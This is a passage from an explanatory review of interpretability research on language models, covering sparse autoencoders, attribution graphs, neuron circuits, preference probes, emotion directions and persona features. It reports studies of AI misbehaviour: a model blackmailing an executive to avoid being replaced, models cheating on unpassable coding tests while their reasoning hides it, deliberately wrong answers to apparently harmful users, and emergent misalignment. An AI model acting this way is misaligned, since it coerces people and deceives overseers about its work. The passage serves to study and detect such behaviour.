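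The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons assigns each concept to a combination of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who studied only neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs, and would struggle to say what it is for. Three neurons form only three pairs, so the scheme gains nothing in this example, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

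Superposition can make concepts interfere with each other. Write the three concepts as (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and suppose a later part of the network detects bread by adding the activations of neurons 2 and 3. Bread gives a total of 2 and a cat gives only 1, so the network can tell them apart. But a cat on a chair gives (2, 1, 1), so the total is 2 even though there is no bread. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how superposition arises in networks small enough to understand fully.

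### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons, and only a few concepts are active at a time, a second network might be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one number for each feature and is usually much longer than x. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations as

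x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction that one feature contributes. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

loss = (sum of squared errors in x̂) + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The second term is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose x is (2, 3) and the autoencoder has three features. The rows of W are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and b is (0, 0, −0.5). Then Wx + b is (−1, −1, 2), so f is (0, 0, 2) and only the third feature is active. If that feature's direction is (1, 1) and c is (0, 0.5), the reconstruction is (2, 2.5). The squared error is 0.25 and the penalty with λ = 0.2 is 0.4, so the total loss is 0.65.

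The other two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), could rebuild x exactly with values 2 and 2.5. But the penalty would be 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, so training favours the single feature, even though it is less accurate. With λ = 0.05, training would favour the pair, because its loss would be 0.225, compared with 0.35 for the single feature. The number of features an activation appears to contain therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

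Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most. Anthropic extracted features from a one-layer model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

### From features to attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one layer, but it doesn't show how they produce the features at the next. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that this is hard to work out because a typical feature combines a huge number of neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear rule. They instead use a transcoder, which has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, rather than rebuilding its own input. Its features can then stand in for the neurons.

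Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders whose features can contribute to every later layer as well as their own. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ f₁ + D₂→₃ f₂ + D₃→₃ f₃

where f₁ lists the features that read from layer 1, and so on. This removes a lot of repetition. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders limited to single layers produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features activating more Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them at the first layer. The merged account is easier to read, but if the model really does build up the concept in stages, it is also less accurate. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features. An average of 235 were active on each token.

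To build an attribution graph for one prompt, the researchers substitute these features for the model's neurons and add error terms that make up whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold the attention heads' patterns at the values they had on that prompt. Only multiplication and addition then remain between one feature and the next, and the contribution of feature s to feature t is simply

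activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose (with made-up numbers) that a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, a "state" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and an error term that contributes −0.3. The input to "Texas" is (3 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.4) − 0.3 = 2.0, and the graph has an arrow for each of the three contributions.

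Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the sign of each contribution and convert it to a share of the receiving feature's total input. The influence of one feature on another along a path is the product of the shares along it. If A is the table of all the direct shares, adding up paths of every length gives

B = A + A² + A³ + …

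The researchers keep only the features that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features but reduces the behaviour explained by only about 20 percent. They then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method did this well enough.

The result describes the substitute, not the model itself. Researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether it works the same way.

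Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The main route in the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, which suggests that the model had not just memorised the sentence, though the graph also showed a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as the two-step account had predicted.

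A similar graph for 36 + 59 contains two routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other determines that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning its own method of adding.

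### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet is a useful test of whether a language model plans ahead, because the model writes one token at a time. It could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could pick the rhyme early and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise. In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku's second line compares a man's hunger to a starving rabbit.

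Tracing the word "rabbit" backwards led to the line break, before the model had written any of the couplet's second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these features contributed to the choice of the final word.

They tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature from another poem. The edit changed the probability of the final word only when they made it at the line break.

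The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted a group of features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used a transition that suited "habit" instead. When they had the model rewrite the whole line after an edit, it often wrote a different sentence. One poem about moonlight originally ended with a line about "the peaceful night", but ended with a meadow's "verdant green" when they activated "green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

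As in the Sokoban experiments, the researchers chose the new outcome in advance, and the model wrote a line that led to it. Ending on "rabbit" could therefore be called a goal, though it lasts for only one line. It is very different from the aims that worried Karnofsky, and the experiment doesn't explain why the model was trying to write a good poem. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the others, or the model doesn't always plan.

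### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are a biased sample but prove that certain mechanisms exist.

Attention is a common cause of failure because a graph includes the information that attention heads moved but not why they moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph showed that a feature active on text following "(b)" contributed to this answer, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

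Other failures come from the transcoder. When the researchers asked for password-stealing software in a prompt written with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had set off the refusal. The graphs also contain only active features, so they miss cases where it matters that one feature has switched another off. Features are often too specific as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" but found no feature active on all twelve.

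The checks have weaknesses too. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the model, the effects on other features matched the graphs' predictions fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in the substitute and in the real model, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged over many layers. They also usually tried an edit over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect.

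Some edits required unnaturally strong activations. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at about four to six times their normal level. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt deliberately searched for such a direction, so it may not be typical of the ones in attribution graphs. Still, the result shows that a direction's effect at high strength may not reveal what it does at its usual strength.

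Outsiders can at least try the method themselves. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt it for small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention. An attention head sets how much to take from an earlier token by comparing the activations at that token with those at the current one. The method breaks this comparison into pairs of features, one at each token, so researchers can see which pairs raise the head's attention and which lower it.

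A few months later, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, in *Circuits Updates*) used these interactions to investigate something that looks a lot like lying. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

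The harmful context might have changed which answer the model represented as correct. The researchers checked this using a "correct answer" feature, which is normally active on the right option. In the harmful context, the feature was weaker overall, but it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 percent of cases. So the model usually still represented the correct answer.

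The attention heads that normally pick out the correct option were often attending to the wrong one, so the problem had arisen by that point, not in a late layer that reversed a correct choice.

Goel and colleagues traced it to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the relevant heads, this feature combines with features that detect harmful phrases to reduce attention. One such pairing was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" features. The usual pull towards the right option remained, but a competing signal interfered with it, and both options received similar amounts of attention.

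| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement added | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful statement, harm detection boosted on the wrong option | 81% |

Suppressing one feature undid nearly all of the effect, and suppressing it in only some of the middle layers' attention heads worked just as well. The last row confirms the account's prediction that making the wrong option look harmful should push attention back to the right one. However, suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option did not reliably help, although the simplest version of the account predicts that it would. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its detection of harm over many features and layers.

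The model answered 62 of 129 questions correctly, about the score expected from coin tosses. If it had always given wrong answers to users with bad intentions, it would have scored close to zero. The result fits a scrambled selection process better than a consistent policy of deceiving such users, although the model might have followed that policy on some questions. A behavioural test would have shown only that the model could answer the questions correctly but got them wrong.

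Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat this work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They don't know where the mechanism came from. The base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns it into an assistant, still answers every question correctly when the harmful statements are present.

### Neurons or learned features

All of these accounts depend on learned features, which reproduce a model imperfectly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when a leading autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the residual stream at a single layer. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

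The researchers Leo Gao and Neel Nanda both replied. Gao basically agreed, but argued that an autoencoder should also be judged on how well people can explain its features. Nanda thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do properly and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

Tracing a circuit means replacing many layers at once, and the errors compound. Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for an 18-layer model on a set of prompts that excluded easy cases, where the original gave its most likely next token a probability above 80 percent. Without error terms to correct the differences, their best substitute matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms.

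A circuit made of the model's own neurons has no reconstruction error. The usual objection was that it would have far too many parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using sentences where the verb has to agree with the subject. The score was how strongly the model preferred the right verb form, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents". They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

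(score with only the circuit intact − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, which should give a faithfulness close to 0.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, which mixes the contributions of different neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

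Arora and colleagues also repeated the study of cities, states and capitals. They found small groups of neurons that represent steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answers. Two teams using different units on different models therefore found the same two-step reasoning, which makes it unlikely that the result was an artifact of the transcoder.

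Cammarata's October 2026 essay goes further and argues that superposition was a misreading. In the original example, he and Olah found a car feature in an image classifier that seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do. He has also trained versions of an improved classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several, rather than packing unrelated concepts together.

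Cammarata reports that 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent muddle to neurons that start out detecting one thing and then extend to things connected with it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts, and on what counts as one job.

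In a companion paper with more testable results, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test because a description that only summarised known examples would be little help in writing passages that activate the neuron more strongly. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

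In work published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap explain part of the earlier confusion. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream (the program is John the Ripper), but an automatic description based on the inputs doesn't mention the name. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In their second post, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

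Learned features can mislead in much the same way. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that seem to be about the colour green and are active when someone asks the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second leads to features for web colour codes, and suppressing it changes the answer when the question is about green's code.

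The best evidence for learned features predates Cammarata's essay. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons after discarding the weaker neuron activations, and the transcoders did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and accuracy. They still considered neurons a usable alternative. Learned features also give a much shorter account of a model, but they leave more of the model out. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly intact, whereas the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 features. These figures illustrate the tradeoff but are not directly comparable, because the models differ and the transcoder's errors are much larger.

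Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons don't contradict the larger number, because their circuit explains only one choice between two verb forms.

Both sides may be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that networks use superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry much more information in limited space, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers could interpret neurons directly but would still need something like an autoencoder for the residual stream. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why autoencoders found sensible features.

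It is also unclear how far the results on neurons extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds them convincing for open models but notes that outsiders can't check them on commercial models whose designs are secret. The writer also points out that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate new and unexpected behaviour. However, a neuron's description is least reliable for inputs unlike those used to write it.

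### Sparser networks and split weights

Another option is to train a network to be easier to trace. OpenAI's *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, describes language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need and studied the remaining circuit.

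A sparse model needs no substitute, because the circuit belongs to the model itself, but nobody uses the model in practice. The OpenAI team reports early work on using sparse models to explain an existing ordinary model, but mainly hopes to train a moderately large model that people can understand completely, perhaps one about as capable as the 2020 model GPT-3. Researchers might learn a lot from it about how language models work in general, but they would not learn a particular commercial model's goals.

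Weight decomposition keeps the ordinary network and splits up its weights instead of its activations. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and the method looks for pieces such that only a few matter on any one input. For example,

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of each table of weights. If the input is (1, 1), the second piece contributes (0, 0) and the first produces the whole output, (4, 4). If the input is (1, −1), only the second piece matters. Each piece is then a candidate for a separate mechanism, and a researcher could study it without first deciding whether neurons or learned features are the right units.

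Linsefors cites a decomposition method called VPD, from Goodfire. When applied to a language model's neuron layers, it found fewer active pieces than there are neurons. If those layers performed many more separate computations than they have neurons, as superposition would suggest, there should have been more pieces. However, the method could have undercounted by missing some mechanisms or merging several into one.

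## Looking for values and preferences in language models

A language model has no value head, so researchers who want to know how it rates different outcomes have to look for a rating in its activations, and there may not be one. The model may write "I'd prefer the kayak" only because those words fit the conversation.

### Fitting a utility scale to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with models' choices. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid strike, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

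They then looked for a single scale, called a utility, that would reproduce these frequencies. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50 percent, 0.5 into 69 percent and 1 into 84 percent.

Suppose (with made-up numbers) that a model chooses a kayak over a parrot 69 percent of the time and a horse over the kayak 84 percent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. The kayak's utility must then be 0.5 above the parrot's, and the horse's 1 above the kayak's. If the parrot's utility is set at 0, the kayak's is 0.5 and the horse's is 1.5. The scale predicts that the model will choose the horse over the parrot with probability Φ(1.5), or 93 percent. If it does,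 one scale describes all three choices. If it usually chooses the parrot, its preferences are circular and no scale can fit them.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the scale has only 1,000 numbers to adjust, so a good fit is not guaranteed. Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable the model, the more accurately the scale predicted comparisons it had not been fitted to. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

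Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although it may deny this preference if someone asks directly.

To look for these utilities inside the models, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations produced by a single outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scale did, so the activations contain enough information to rank an outcome even when the model sees no alternative. However, the probes may have detected how pleasant most people would consider the outcome, which a model trained on human writing would probably represent anyway.

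Mazeika and colleagues did not try steering along the probe's direction. They did change one small model's preferences by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But fine-tuning can alter any part of a network, so the increase does not show that the probed utilities had been producing the model's choices.

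### Does the scale survive a change of wording?

To test whether such preferences shift with the wording of the question, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long passages of software code. The average utilities remained highly correlated in the two models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

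The order of the options caused more trouble. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit the models' other choices much better. That supports their interpretation, but a scale built from averages may still predict a model's answer to any one question poorly.

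Telling a model who it was supposed to be had a far larger effect than these variations, which all kept the meaning of the question the same. The correlation between the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, but between Sanders and Donald Trump it was only 0.13.

### Steering a preference

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a LessWrong post, looked for "evaluative representations", roughly internal states that encode how much a model wants something and help drive its choices. Steering with the direction it found had a weak but statistically significant effect.

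A later paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), reports much stronger control. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. In the open model Gemma-3-27B, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. This controlled which task the model chose, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The method worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was benign.

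When both tasks were benign, pushing one task down could completely determine the choice, but pushing one up had only a slight effect. The researchers suggest that this is because the model already rated most ordinary tasks highly. Steering was most effective at layer 23, whereas the probe generalised best at layer 32, so a researcher who steered only at layer 32 would have underestimated this direction's effect on the model's choices.

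The direction also tracked the model's preferences as different prompts changed them. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicted and steered the choices of very different characters played by the same model.

This is the closest candidate so far to a chess engine's evaluation, because researchers can read it and overwrite it to change the model's choice in the direction they intended. But in the experiments, models choose between descriptions of tasks, and a model that picks a task from a list may not work any harder on it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tried to address this by comparing models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment where choices could carry costs and rewards.

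### Estimates of success

A chess network's evaluation forecasts the game's result, and a language model might contain a similar forecast of whether its own work will succeed.

Systems that learn from rewards often improve their forecasts using the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value expected before a step, V(s′) is the value expected after it, r is any reward received, and γ discounts later rewards. If the expected value rises from 0.4 to 0.7 without any reward yet, and γ is 1, the error is +0.3. Things are going better than expected, so the earlier forecast should go up. Neuroscientists have found signals much like this in dopamine neurons.

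Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B three simple reward-learning tasks to work out from examples in its prompt. They found sparse autoencoder features that closely matched temporal difference errors, which measure how much better or worse an outcome is than predicted. Intervening on the features showed that the model used them to compute these errors and the value of each action. The model had been trained only to predict text. However, the rewards were part of the task in the prompt, and a model could track them, as it would the score in a story about a card game, without pursuing them outside the task.

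In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a model's internal estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. They trained a small probe to predict success from the residual stream, and found that it worked about as well when given fewer than 1 percent of the stream's numbers. They call these numbers "value neurons", although each is a position in the residual stream, not a neuron in the sense used so far.

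Before a model began its answer, the probe's score modestly predicted whether the answer would be right. The probe averaged 0.67 over four models and two sets of questions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones scores 1. Asking the models how confident they were scored 0.52. The length of the question alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both sets. By the end of a finished answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

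A probe trained on one set of mathematics questions still scored 0.69 on another set, where question length scored 0.66. Many of the same positions appeared in the base model, before any training with rewards for correct answers.

To test whether a model trained for reasoning uses these positions, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of them to zero in one early layer.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
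|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (recalling facts) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing random positions hardly changed accuracy on MATH500. The model's reasoning clearly depends on something stored in the chosen positions, but that may not be an estimate of success. A model that had lost only this estimate might be expected to persist with bad approaches or abandon good ones. Zeroing the chosen positions in another layer reduced accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2 percent, which looks more like general damage to reasoning. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and mention that the chosen positions may overlap with unusually large activations. A more specific test would raise or lower the estimate and check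 whether the model changes its approach as predicted.

They also trained a second probe to predict how the chance of success changes from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. Using this probe to choose among four possible continuations at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3 percent on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random. This does not show that the model itself uses the information to choose its next step.

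An estimate of correctness also need not determine the answer, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiple-choice answers to users who seemed to mean harm.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* links success to something more like wanting. The researchers rewarded and punished several models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations, then extracted a direction for each kind of outcome. On tasks unrelated to the maze, the punishment direction promoted words for failure and impossibility, and steering with it made the models describe themselves more negatively. It also aligned with directions for negative emotions. The researchers argue that training made use of the base model's existing representation of how well things are going relative to the system's goals.

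### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied such emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which left a direction for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

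The directions responded to more than emotion words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, raising only the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed which emotion directions were active.

To test for an effect on preferences, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and rated each activity using Elo, the rating system used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The "blissful" direction tended to be active on highly rated activities (a correlation of 0.71) and the "hostile" direction on poorly rated ones (−0.74).

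Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points would mean that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen 77 percent of the time. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a direction's association with preference before steering and its steering effect was 0.85. The steering was strong, at half the average size of the residual stream, so these results may not show how much the directions affect preferences at ordinary levels.

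Much weaker pushes changed the model's behaviour. In one test, the model plays a company's AI assistant, which learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model, because the final version recognised the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. Without a push, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Pushing the stream towards "desperate" by one-twentieth of its average size raised the rate to 72 percent, and an equal push away from "calm" raised it to 66 percent. Reversing either push reduced the rate to zero.

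The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated, for instance by writing code that worked only on the examples in the test. Cheating rose from about 5 percent with the strongest steering away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with the strongest steering towards it. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of desperation even when steering had made it cheat, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause.

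These directions do not form a single scale from bad to good. Pushing towards "happy" and pushing towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Pushing slightly towards "angry" increased it, but pushing hard made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten to reveal. Pushing towards "loving" made the model too ready to agree with users, while pushing away from it made the model harsh.

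These emotion directions mostly track whichever emotion matters to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood of the assistant. The same directions serve for the assistant, the user and characters in a story, so someone who saw "desperate" become active would still have to find out whose desperation it was. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model largely inherited these representations from its original training on human writing, and they do not claim that it feels anything.

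### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traced it to features that represent kinds of character, the most influential being a "toxic persona". Steering towards these features increased the misbehaviour, and steering away from them reduced it. The toxic persona feature could also distinguish misaligned models from others, and sometimes signalled misalignment before behavioural tests did. Further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the problem.

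The finding has also held up in four open models studied in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 percent of cases and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. A search of a million web documents for text connected with the features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination.

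A feature discovered in a model that already misbehaves might be a result of the change in behavior instead of its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any harmful training and comparing them with random directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. It proposes testing this by carrying out the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires as each character normally would. If the assistant still turns villainous, damage to that ability can't be the whole explanation.

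A persona feature affects many of a model's choices at once, but it does not indicate which outcome the model would rank first.

### One value system, a character, or many tendencies

There are at least three ways to interpret these findings. Mazeika and colleagues favour the first, that large models have coherent value systems that increasingly guide their decisions. *AI Wellbeing* provides some support, since several independent measures of what models treat as good or bad for themselves agree more closely as models grow.

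On another view, the values belong to a character the model is playing. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. This view fits the persona features and the change in utilities between Sanders and Trump. Even if it is correct, blackmail sent in character would still be harmful.

Or a model may have only a collection of local tendencies, which produce a tidy scale when researchers average over enough similar questions. The short-lived emotion directions fit this view, as does the maze agent that was drawn to both the cheese and the corner. This view explains less well why one preference direction works across so many tasks and characters.

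The three views predict different results in experiments that researchers could run:

| Experiment | One value system | A character | Local tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model characters with opposing values | The same preferences keep showing through | The whole ranking changes but remains coherent | Some choices change and no single scale fits well |
| Train in a new preference while the model plays one character, then switch characters | The preference carries over | The preference largely disappears | The preference appears only in situations like those in training |
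| Use simple choices to predict behaviour in long, unfamiliar tasks | Predictions hold for any character | Predictions hold while the character stays the same | Predictions often fail |

The existing evidence bears mainly on the first experiment. It suggests that there is a shared mechanism for ranking options, but that the character supplies much of the ranking. That would be a little like Shannon's program with coefficients that a prompt can change. But a person can fill in a questionnaire as Donald Trump without adopting his values, so answers given in character are weak evidence that the model has no more stable values of its own. The second and third experiments would be more informative, especially if the model had to give up something it ordinarily prefers to stay in character.

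If the values belong mostly to the character the network plays, researchers could inspect the network, describe the ordinary assistant's preferences accurately, and still not know what the same network would do after a prompt or a little fine-tuning changed the character.

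## Translating internal states into words

A probe measures only the property its designer chose, and someone has to work out what each feature in a sparse autoencoder stands for. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 turn an activation directly into text. The results are much easier to read, but a language model can write a plausible account of almost anything, so researchers have to check how much of the text comes from the activation.

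### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They take an activation v from the original model and give the copy a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder in front. At the placeholder, they change the copy's own residual stream h to

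h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where |h| is the length of the list h, meaning the square root of the sum of its squares. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, they shrink v to a fifth of its size before adding it.

Training requires questions with known answers, and the researchers used about a million examples. Some are questions about an instruction the original model was following, such as to act like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activation.

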